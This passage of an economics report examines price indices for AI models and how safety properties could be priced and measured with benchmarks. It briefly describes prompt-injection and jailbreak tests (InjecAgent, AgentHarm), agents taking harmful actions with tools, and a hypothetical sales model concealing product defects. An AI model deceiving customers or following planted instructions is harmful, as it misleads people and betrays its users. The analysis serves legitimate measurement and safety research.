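The left side is the change in the log index. The first bracket is the change in the average log price of the models on sale, and the second is the change in their average capability, valued at the regression's implicit price $\beta$. Over these 18 months the average log price rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which was worth 0.58 a year at the estimated implicit prices. The index therefore fell by 0.51 a year (0.07 − 0.58). The whole decline comes from improved capability, since average prices rose slightly.

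The index fell in steps as new models entered the data. Half of the decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered, and September 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano entered. In the three months with the largest changes, models already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002. From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so the annual rate reflects a fall that happened entirely in 2025.

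Zhu's first version of the study reported a faster decline, 0.73 a year, because it included August 2026. Zhu had taken that month's prices from live web pages and every earlier month's from archives. Of the 295 listings in July, 286 disappeared in August, mainly because the new source labelled them differently. The 203 models Zhu found in both months had a median price change of zero. The change of data source had appeared in the index as a fall in prices, so Zhu ended the main period in July instead.

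### Rankings and distances

Some models have many test scores and others have very few, so some capability estimates are much more precise than others. Zhu tried three ways of handling the error. The method chosen in advance draws 20 plausible capabilities for each model, calculates the index with each set and combines the results, giving an annual decline of 0.51. It tends to understate the link between price and capability because it draws capabilities without using prices. Regression calibration pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month, and gives a decline of 0.75. The simplest method treats every estimate as exact and gives 0.89. Zhu doesn't know which method is correct for these data.

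Zhu also checked the anchors for contamination, which happens when test questions leak into training data and raise some models' scores above what their general capability would predict. Zhu compared models released in different years and found that six of the nine anchors with enough data behaved differently from year to year. One of the six was GPQA Diamond, the benchmark that sets the scale's zero and unit. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

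Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. The models' ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the old and new scales. The price index changed much more, as these annual falls in log prices show. A negative bound means prices may have risen.

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Without the six suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
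| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Dropping the anchors lowers the rate by 0.40 under regression calibration and by 0.51 when the estimates are treated as exact. Under the plausible-values method, it lowers the rate by only 0.17, and the interval for that reduction includes zero.

A price index can change with the choice of capability scale even when the scales rank the models in the same order. Suppose models A and B are on sale in year 1, model C replaces them in year 2, and two scales rank all three in the same order.

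| Model | Year on sale | Price | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | $2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | $2 | 2 | 3 |

On the first scale, one extra unit of capability doubled the price in year 1. Model C is one unit better than B, so it would have cost $4 in year 1. It sells for $2, so the price at constant capability has halved. On the second scale, two extra units doubled the price, so one unit multiplied it by about 1.41. Model C would then have cost $2.83 in year 1, and the price has fallen by only 29%. The prices and the ranking are the same on both scales, but the index differs because the gap between A and B, relative to the gap between B and C, is larger on the second scale.

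Much the same happened in Zhu's data. When estimates were treated as exact, removing the anchors reduced the typical price premium for one standard deviation of capability from about 170% to about 60%. The average measured gain in capability stayed at about 1.5 standard deviations, but its estimated value in the regression fell by about half.

Stretching the whole capability scale evenly doesn't change a hedonic index. If every capability estimate doubles, the implicit price of a unit of capability halves. The index depends on the relative distances between models, which a ranking doesn't determine.

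Most of the usual checks on a capability scale would miss this problem. Zhu's scale agreed well with a similar index from the research group Epoch AI, with a rank correlation of 0.93, and newer models generally scored higher. But these checks only compare the order of models, and Zhu notes that almost any competent measure of capability would pass them. A stricter comparison using answers to individual questions on five benchmarks gave a median rank correlation of 0.73, and only 0.10 on chess puzzles.

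Zhu's audit can't establish which set of anchors gives the right distances. The list of suspect anchors came from the same audit, so the slower decline isn't independent evidence that they are faulty. In all six combinations, prices still fall at least 4.7 times as fast in the central estimate as in the matched-model index. The direction of the difference looks fairly robust, but its size is very uncertain.

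### The cost of a finished task

Buyers want a finished piece of work, and models differ in how many tokens they use to produce it. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the same job costs 50% more.

Zhu tried to allow for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The results don't establish any quality-adjusted decline in the price per completed task. Depending on the method and the months covered, the central estimates range from a fall of 0.58 a year in logs to a rise of 0.79, and every interval includes zero.

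The main weakness is that Artificial Analysis measured token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all earlier months. The data would therefore miss any change in how wordy a model had become since its release. Zhu recommends measuring token use every month.

### Why other measures fall faster

Several other groups have estimated how quickly AI is getting cheaper, and their answers differ enormously.

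In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) built quality-adjusted indicators for the OECD. According to the OECD's methodological note, *AIKoD data*, the underlying database combines providers' catalogue prices with an average of several benchmark scores and covers images and audio as well as text. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) divided the price per token of each of 21 releases by leading developers by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Epoch AI scale that Zhu used as a check.

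Other measures track the cheapest way to reach a given standard. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, sorted models into capability tiers and tracked the cheapest model in each. They combined the tiers with a Fisher index, then adjusted for answers getting longer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running an entire benchmark and focused on models that no earlier model beat on both score and cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks. Epoch AI had earlier done a similar analysis using token prices on six benchmarks.

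| Measure | What it follows | Annual fall | Price divided each year by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Leading developers' new models | 38.5% | 1.6 |
| Zhu | All models with a price and test scores | 40% | 1.7 |
| André and colleagues | Text, image and audio models | about 58% | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run, best-value models | 80% to 90% | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score | 92% | 13 |
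| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier | 94% | 16 |
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Cheapest token price for a score | 89% to 99.9% | 9 to 900 |

The figure for André and colleagues comes from Zhu, who reports that their index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025.

Part of the gap comes from following the cheapest model instead of the whole market. A buyer who needs a certain level of performance can switch to the cheapest model that meets it, while an index of all models also includes many that are poor value. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 5.3 a year among the best-value models and 3.8 among all models. On a set of mathematics competition problems, the factors were 11.7 and 7.0.

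That can't explain everything, because the prices of the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell much more slowly. The lowest price per token fell by about 37% a year among models above the January 2025 median of capability, and by about 57% a year among those above the 75th percentile.

The measured fall in price also depends heavily on the standard that researchers choose. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7 in the lowest. A very high score is expensive when a model first reaches it, so the price has more room to fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 750,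 much faster than their average rate.

Meanwhile, the best available model has become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The two trends are compatible because each new record required a larger model or much more reasoning.

The measured price decline also depends on token use and weighting. Korinek and McKelvey's price per token fell by 97% a year before they allowed for longer answers and by 94% afterwards, which reduced the annual gain from a factor of 35 to a factor of 16. Zhu's main index gives little-used models as much weight as popular ones. Zhu could weight by use for 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, and this steepened the annual decline from 86% to 95%. Korinek and McKelvey's prices come from the same marketplace, which may help explain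 why their decline is so steep.

Bontadini and colleagues' slower rate has a different problem, because it comes from dividing prices by scores on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150, so dividing by the scores treats a GPT-5 token as 15% more output than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet token. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the rankings and distances would stay the same, but a GPT-5 token would count as 67% more output. Zhu's regression gives the same result wherever the zero is, though both methods need the distances between scores to be meaningful.

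Bontadini and colleagues doubt that hedonic regression suits AI, because the method needs a stable set of characteristics and AI often progresses in jumps. Zhu partly avoids this problem by using one broad characteristic and letting its implicit price change. The jumps still appear in the results as the steps in February and September 2025.

Any estimate of quantity would depend mostly on which of these indices is used. If spending on AI services doubled in a year, Zhu's matched-model index would imply that buyers got about 2.1 times as much AI, the hedonic index 3.3 times as much, and Korinek and McKelvey's deflator more than 30 times as much.

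### Applying the method to safety

Hedonic adjustment using public test scores is feasible for AI, but Zhu adjusts prices for capability, with benchmarks that cover skills such as mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. These benchmarks don't measure safety, so a price rise that pays for greater safety would look like inflation.

A safety index would therefore need its own scale, and someone would have to check the distances between scores as well as their order. Developers can train on published safety tests as they can on published exams, so contamination is a risk here too.

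Suppose three assistants resist 90%, 95% and 99% of planted instructions. The improvement from 90% to 95% is larger in percentage points than the improvement from 95% to 99%, but less than half as large in log odds, the units of Zhu's equation. If each improvement cost $1 million, the first would be the better buy in percentage points and the second would be the better buy in log odds, although both scales rank the assistants in the same order. To choose between the scales, we would need evidence about harm, such as how much less thieves steal when fewer of their attacks succeed.

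## Safety that buyers pay for and safety that protects others

Hedonic regression can only value what buyers pay for, and some safety features mostly protect other people. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics faced this problem in 1970, when clean-air rules were adding pollution controls to new cars. It had to decide whether a car with cleaner exhaust was better or just more expensive, and it reversed its position twice. Much of the argument over that decision also applies to AI models.

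### The smog-control decision

The bureau publishes a consumer price index, which tracks what households pay, and a producer price index, which tracks what firms receive.

In October 1970 the Bureau of Labor Statistics decided to count mandated smog controls as a price increase in the Consumer Price Index. The bureau reasoned that owners got the same services from their cars with or without the devices, according to its paper *The Treatment of Mandated Pollution Control Measures in the CPI*. The economist Robert Pollak supplied the theory. He accepted that clean air affects the cost of living, but argued that nobody knew how to measure air quality or how much it mattered to each consumer.

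In March 1971, a committee of three government agencies overturned the decision. It held that the devices were real output of the car industry, and that the consumer index should treat them the same way output statistics did. Smog controls then counted as quality improvements until the end of 1998.

In January 1999 the bureau returned to its original position for the consumer index. It illustrates the rule with an imaginary law that requires a new tyre tread to reduce wear on highways. If the tread does nothing for the driver, the whole price increase counts as inflation, just as a road tax on tyres would. If the new tyres also last longer, the bureau subtracts the value of the extra mileage, because drivers would pay for that themselves. The bureau kept adjusting for car safety features because it could assign their benefits to individuals. It stressed that the decision was not a judgment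 that clean air is worthless.

The earlier adjustments had made a large difference to some parts of the consumer index.

| Part of the index | Period (December to December) | Published rise | Rise without pollution adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | 1968 to 1997 | 174.2% | 230.2% |
| Light trucks | 1983 to 1997 | 51.4% | 55.1% |
| Used cars | 1987 to 1997 | 27.2% | 28.8% |
| Motor fuel | 1993 to 1997 | 7.5% | 15.4% |
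| All items | 1968 to 1997 | 354.4% | 357.7% |

If the bureau had never adjusted for pollution controls, the same spending on new cars in 1997 would have counted as about 17% less in real terms.

The producer index still counts both smog controls and safety features as quality. List prices of 2001 model-year cars rose by $422.51 on average, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Value of quality changes in 2001 model-year cars* (2000) attributes $212.67 of that to quality, including $67.65 for clean-air changes and $25.16 for mandated safety changes. The price increase after quality adjustment was $209.84. It would have been $277.49 if the clean-air changes had been treated as inflation, as they are in the consumer index.

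The line between protecting the buyer and protecting others is not always clear. Under its current vehicle guidelines, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts both indices for changes to occupants' safety, but its worked example includes a $120 rear-view camera, which mainly protects people behind the car.

The bureau also had a consistency problem. Power companies had installed smokestack scrubbers under similar laws, and the bureau had always counted the resulting rise in electricity bills as inflation in the consumer index. It also made no adjustment when people improved the air by cycling to work. Crediting one source of clean air and ignoring the others could bias the index. The same bias could arise if we credited an AI model's misuse filter with making the world safer but ignored a rival model released without one.

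### Measuring a laboratory's output and its customers' gains

Triplett argued that both sides of the dispute between user value and resource cost were right, but about different indices. An index of input prices tracks what a buyer must pay to get a fixed result. If a new machine lets a factory produce more, statisticians should adjust this index for the value of the extra production, whatever the machine cost to build. An index of output prices tracks what a producer earns from a fixed set of resources. If the new machine takes more steel and labour to build, statisticians should adjust this index for the cost of those resources, whether or not buyers like the result. Triplett notes that the things firms sometimes produce that users don't want still count as output.

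Resource cost measures how much safety work an AI laboratory produced with its staff and computing power, while user value measures how much better its product became for customers. Suppose an assistant's monthly price rises from $20 to $22. The laboratory spends $1.50 of the increase on a misuse filter and $0.50 on honesty training, which subscribers value at $0.50. By resource cost, the whole increase pays for quality, so the quality-adjusted price hasn't risen. By user value, only the honesty training counts, so the quality-adjusted price has risen by 7.5%. If the filter also blocks harmless requests that were worth $1 a month to each subscriber, the rise is 12.5%.

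Neither calculation measures how well the filter protects the public. The filter's resource cost is $1.50 a month regardless of how many frauds it stops.

A common objection to resource cost is that it ignores improvements that cost nothing extra. Triplett replies that this objection confuses better technology with a change in the product. For example, a reduction in planted-instruction attacks might have cost $10 million with last year's methods but cost only $2 million with this year's. We can value the improvement at either figure, as long as we hold the technology constant. This is the choice between a Laspeyres and a Paasche index. If we use last year's cost, output rises by more than spending.

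Statisticians rarely know what a current product would have cost to make with earlier technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes no quality adjustment when new technology improves a car at no extra cost. If statisticians applied that rule to AI, they would not count the improvement from a cheap training method that made every model safer.

The choice of index also affects which industry appears to become less productive. Triplett (1977), in *The Impact on Econometric Models of the Present Treatment of Smog*, considers an industry that must add equipment to the machines it makes, and a second industry that buys the machines but gains nothing from the equipment. If the equipment counts as quality, the buyers seem to use more machinery for the same output, so their measured productivity falls. If it doesn't count, the machine makers' measured productivity falls and the buyers face higher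 prices. A company that rents an AI model to process insurance claims is in the buyers' position when the developer adds a filter the company has no use for.

Triplett also mentions early evidence on how car owners viewed smog controls. Richard Parks studied when people scrapped old cars and found that owners behaved as if new cars had become more expensive than the official index showed. This is consistent with owners regarding smog controls as a cost, though Triplett didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

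### Who gains from each property

Robustness, honesty, refusal accuracy and misuse resistance differ in how much of their benefit goes to the buyer. Refusal accuracy has two rows in the table below because its two error rates affect different people. The last column shows what we should expect from this division of benefits, assuming buyers can compare models.

| Property | Benefit to the buyer | Benefit to others | Likely implicit price |
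|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to planted instructions | Fewer thefts and botched tasks | Fewer attacks sent through hijacked assistants | Positive |
| Honesty | More reliable answers | Less deception of a business's customers | Usually positive |
| Answering harmless requests | More work finished | Small | Positive |
| Declining harmful requests | Less legal and reputational risk for some businesses | Protection from harm | Small or zero |
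| Misuse resistance | Small, with some inconvenience | Most of the benefit | Zero or negative |

A model's honesty is usually valuable to the person reading its answers, but someone else may be paying for the model. A shop that uses a model as a sales assistant might earn more if the model conceals a product's defects. The shop's customers would want to know about the defects, but they have no say in which model the shop rents.

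Misuse resistance is the closest of the four to a smog control. Suppose an assistant has 10 million subscribers, and its developer adds a filter that prevents $100 million a year of fraud against people who don't subscribe. The filter also blocks some harmless requests, so each subscriber would pay $2 a year less for the assistant. A hedonic index would record this as a $20 million loss of quality, but the filter's net benefit to everyone affected is $80 million a year, before the cost of running it.

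### Adding safety scores to the price regression

We can test these expectations, at least in principle, by adding safety scores to Zhu's regression of AI prices on capability:

$$\ln p_{mt} = \alpha + \beta\theta_m + \gamma_R R_m + \gamma_H H_m + \gamma_A A_m + \gamma_M M_m + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{mt}$$

Here $p_{mt}$ is the price of model $m$ in month $t$, $\theta_m$ is its capability and $\delta_t$ is the effect of the month. The safety scores are $R$ for robustness, $H$ for honesty, $A$ for refusal accuracy and $M$ for misuse resistance. Each $\gamma$ is an implicit price. If $\gamma_R$ is 0.1 and we measure robustness in standard deviations, a model one standard deviation more robust costs about 10.5% more than an equally capable model whose other scores are the same.

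Suppose the regression gives a precise estimate of zero for $\gamma_M$. Buyers then pay about the same for models with high and low misuse resistance, other things being equal, and a hedonic index would not count better misuse resistance as higher quality. Misuse resistance could still have social value, because the people it protects took no part in the sales. It could also still cost money to produce, since developers may absorb the cost to avoid losing customers. The zero could also result from opposite preferences cancelling out, for example if hospitals pay extra for cautious models and security researchers pay extra for permissive ones.

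We would learn even less from an imprecise estimate of zero. If nearly all the models score between 97% and 99% on a test, the scores vary too little for us to estimate what a higher score is worth.

A positive coefficient would be hard to interpret too, because safer models may be more expensive for other reasons. Capability is the most obvious one, and controlling for it only works if we measure it accurately. Suppose two models both have an estimated capability of 1 standard deviation, but their true capabilities are 0.8 and 1.2. In Zhu's most recent data, one standard deviation of capability multiplied the price by about 1.6, so the more capable model should cost about 21% more. If it also has the higher safety score, the regression will wrongly attribute that 21% to safety.

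Brand is another possible reason, since a well-known company might both charge more for its name and spend more on safety testing. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who had heard of ChatGPT but never used it, 54% put it among their three most trusted assistants. The equivalent figures were 60% for Google's Gemini and 41% for Anthropic's Claude, compared with 76% among Claude's own users. People who have never used an assistant are presumably judging it by reputation, and they might pay for that reputation whatever the assistant's test scores.

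Adding a separate effect for each company would remove the average brand premium. But it would also limit the comparison to models from the same company, which often have similar safeguards.

The tests also miss some safety measures. One developer may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, while another relies on monitoring accounts and closing suspicious ones. The first will score better on a refusal test even if the second prevents more harm. If business customers know about the monitoring and pay for it, the regression will understate what they would pay for safety.

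A cleaner test would follow one model before and after its developer changed a safeguard. Providers seldom change the price of an existing model, however, so the effect would probably appear in sales. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, gives some indirect support for looking at sales. Greater trust in AI went with higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee at all (odds ratio 1.52), but among people who would pay something, trust had no significant association with the amount. If safety works the same way, it will attract customers without raising prices, and a price regression will miss it.

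### What buyers pay for AI safety

There is very little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on what buyers pay for any of the four properties. The available studies analyze prices without separating safety from capability, or survey people about related features such as privacy.

Anthropic came close to a natural experiment in June 2026, when it released two versions of the same underlying model at the same price, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Claude Fable 5 had safeguards that passed risky requests to a weaker model, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic said the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

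The equal prices reflect Anthropic's pricing policy rather than the value buyers place on the safeguards or their absence, because Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations. A security company that would have paid double couldn't buy it without approval, so its willingness to pay had no effect on the price. The prices were still equal in November. CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud costs, reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5.2 to $8 and $40 that month, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting prices for the restricted version.

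The two versions also show why it is hard to hold capability constant. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than Mythos 5.2 (74.6% versus 75.3%) because the safeguards interrupted some of its work. A regression that used these scores would count those interruptions as lower capability, so the misuse coefficient would capture less of the safeguards' effect on price.

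*Lumen-bench* (2026) compares the prices of 30 models with how often they took harmful actions when given software tools. More expensive models tended to do so less often (rank correlation −0.378). The median rate was 0.17% in the most expensive group and 2.53% in the cheapest. The two middle groups did worse than the cheapest, at 6.03% and 4.34%, and rates within one of them ranged from 0.05% to 45.99%. Because the comparison doesn't control for capability, the low rates among expensive models are weak evidence that buyers paid for safety.

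Some buyers dislike limits on how they may use a model. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Department of War moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute about military use. This is consistent with a negative implicit price for such limits, but the department was also in a political conflict with the company and wanted more than one supplier.

Zou's survey gives dollar values, though for privacy and advertising. Each participant made six choices between two imaginary plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans varied in price, human review of conversations, use of conversations for training, and sponsored answers. Removing human review raised the chance that people chose a plan by 11.6 percentage points, while each extra dollar a month lowered it by about 1 point. Zou uses the ratio of these effects to estimate that removing human review was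 worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97.

The aversion to human review matters for misuse resistance because investigating misuse may require someone to read conversations. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks, and logs any human access to it. If business customers dislike human review as Zou's consumers do, this monitoring would lower what they are willing to pay even if it never blocked a request.

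People don't always act on the values they state. Over 80% of Zou's participants were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Safety test results are likely to be even less familiar, which would keep their implicit prices low.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Participants favoured privacy, fairness and transparency most, ahead of the principle that covers safety and preventing harm. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no strong preference for any principle except responsibility, which Carroll and colleagues interpret as leaving the matter to regulators. If so, these people may want safe AI but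 be unwilling to choose products on that basis, and neither market prices nor a survey of buyers would measure how much they want it.

### Substitutes for missing prices

Economists have several ways to value things that nobody buys directly. In the smog case, the Bureau of Labor Statistics said that one could value clean air by its effects on deaths or medical costs, but that there was no consensus on how to do it. These methods work best for frequent, modest harms, and all of them are difficult to apply to rare catastrophes.

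**The value of a statistical life.** Dangerous jobs often pay more than similar safe ones. If each of 10,000 workers accepts an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of dying, they receive $10 million in total for one expected extra death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. Car prices can give a similar estimate. If buyers pay $500 for an airbag that lowers their risk of death by 1 in 20,000, the implied value is again $10 million.

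These estimates are implicit prices from hedonic regressions, so unmeasured differences between jobs or cars can bias them, but we can also apply them to people outside the sale. If making a hospital's AI system more robust prevents two deaths a year, we can value the improvement at about $20 million a year, even though the patients didn't choose the system.

The method fails when the risk is large. Someone who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $5 million for a 1 in 2 chance, although both imply the same value of life. A global catastrophe also exposes everyone at once, so there are no safer jobs with lower wages to use as a comparison. And adding up individual deaths leaves out the loss of governments, hospitals and future generations.

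Zou's choice-survey method could include the people whom misuse resistance protects, as well as subscribers. We could ask a representative sample of the public to choose between policies that differ in tax cost and in how much they lower the risk of an AI-assisted attack. This would at least produce a value for third-party protection, which a regression on AI prices can't do.

People struggle to compare very small probabilities. They often give similar values to risk reductions that differ tenfold, a pattern called scope insensitivity. If a household would pay $30 a year to cut the risk of a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and the same amount to cut it by 1 in 1 million, the implied values of preventing the catastrophe differ by a factor of ten, and we can't tell from the survey which one to use.

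**Insurance and liability.** An insurance premium covers expected claims plus the insurer's costs and profit. If insurers charged less to companies that used safer AI models, the discount would be a market price for safety. That price would reflect the value of preventing some harm to third parties, because courts can make companies pay for such harm.

Insurance coverage is shrinking for the AI risks we would need to price. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. An excluded risk has no premium, so we can't use premiums to infer the value of reducing it. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government measures to rebuild the market.

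Large losses can also exceed what anyone can pay. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. A value based on the developer's liability would count only 1% of the harm.

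Share prices have a similar limit. Brookings cites research in which companies with high exposure to cyberattacks earned investors about 0.33% a month less than more secure companies, but shareholders' losses leave out much of the damage to customers and strangers.

The most direct method is to estimate expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its cost, then calculate how much a safety improvement lowers the total. Banks and police forces have records of common frauds from which we can estimate both numbers. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the probability has to come from models and expert judgment.

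Suppose two experts agree that a misuse filter would halve the chance of an attack that kills a million people. One thinks the filter lowers the annual chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, which saves 50 lives a year on average. At $10 million per life, that is worth $500 million a year. The other thinks the chance falls from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million, which is worth $5 million a year. In Gan's model of safety research, both would count as one halving of the hazard, even though the dollar values differ by a factor of 100. Several decades without an attack would do little to settle which expert is right.

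## What AI safety tests measure and whether they share one scale

A price regression can only include safety if someone first turns robustness, honesty, refusal accuracy and misuse resistance into numbers. Researchers have published hundreds of tests that could supply these numbers, and most report a percentage. To combine the percentages sensibly, we need to know what a point on each test represents and whether the tests measure one underlying quantity or several.

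### Pass rates and harm

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 of them (81%) test only for predefined, known risks. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. Another 33 test for new forms of a known risk, for instance by automatically rewriting prompts until one works. Five cover problems that machine-learning researchers understand well but safety testers rarely check, such as the drop in performance on unfamiliar data. Only two test for problems nobody had predicted.

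An index built on the 170 would miss new risks, just as a price index with an old shopping basket misses new products. It would keep rising as models got better at handling the listed risks, even if criminals had started exploiting a new one.

The review also found that 166 benchmarks, or 79%, have a pass rate as their main or only result. A model usually passes by refusing. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), researchers generally define safety as refusing harmful questions, though some now also give credit for a helpful explanation.

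Suppose a model passes on 97% of the prompts. This doesn't mean that 3% of its conversations cause harm. Test authors pick dangerous prompts on purpose, while most real users want help with things like homework or emails. To estimate how often a model gives harmful answers in practice, we also need to know how often people ask for them. Yu and colleagues multiply the two:

$$\text{harmful answers per query} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of queries asking for harmful content}$$

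They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. The share of each kind of request comes from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot queries.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
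| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are about four points apart, but the model answers nearly ten times as many requests for sexual content. Per million queries of all kinds, one extra percentage point of refusal would stop about 590 answers for sexual content and 5 for self-harm. Those two improvements count equally in a plain average of the four refusal rates.

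The last column still doesn't measure harm, because one answer about suicide methods may do more damage than a thousand pieces of erotica. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in just 14 of the 36.

Harm also depends on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues tested how well chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude. The estimate relies on surveys and assumptions about use, not on observed harm. Even so, it illustrates how two models could score equally on an index of model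 properties but differently on an index of harm.

Getting from a failure rate to a sum of money takes even more steps. Yu and colleagues work through the case of a chatbot with 1,000 daily users whose operator might have to pay copyright damages:

$$0.6\% \times 1\% \times 0.2\% \times 3.65\text{ million} \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly cost of lawsuits over copyright violations by a jailbroken GPT-4 Turbo by multiplying five numbers. The first is the rate at which jailbreaks got the model to violate copyright on a benchmark called HarmBench. The other four are the share of real queries that use a jailbreak, the chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries a year and a typical award. These four are at least as uncertain as the benchmark result. The share of queries, 1%, covers jailbreaks on every subject, and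 an award near the top of the historical range, $2.9 million, would raise the total to about $1.3 million. Yu and colleagues round their estimate to $10,000 and offer it only as an order of magnitude.

### Scores that don't require good judgment

Some scoring rules give high marks to a model that makes no distinctions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a check of four safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one of the tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each record safe or unsafe.

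R-Judge's headline score is F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of records labelled "unsafe" that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Now imagine a program that answers "unsafe" every time. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, which we can call $\pi$. In R-Judge 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so $\pi = 0.527$ and

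$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored on R-Judge did worse than a program that labels every record unsafe. Their F1 scores were between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. The program's score depends only on the share of records that are unsafe. If 90% were unsafe, it would score 0.95.

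Real models can also get similar F1 scores in very different ways. OpenAI's o3-mini wrongly flagged only 3% of the harmless records but missed almost half of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B caught practically every unsafe record but also flagged 96% of the harmless ones, and its published error rates imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on harmless and unsafe records, separates the two models. o3-mini gets 0.76, while Llama gets 0.52, close to the 0.5 for the program that always answers "unsafe".

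A model can also look safe because it is incompetent. InjecAgent, another of the four tests, plants malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. Llama 3.1 8B gave a usable response in only 116 of 300 cases, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting every garbled response as safe raises the model's score to 74%, and counting them all as successful attacks lowers it to 12%.

AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks, has a similar problem because it counts a model that tries and fails as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed all three tests, although it was among the weakest on science questions. The score doesn't show how much of that result came from refusals and how much from failed attempts. Making an agent better at every kind of task could therefore lower its safety score, even if the agent was no more willing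 to do harm.

### How many scales the scores need

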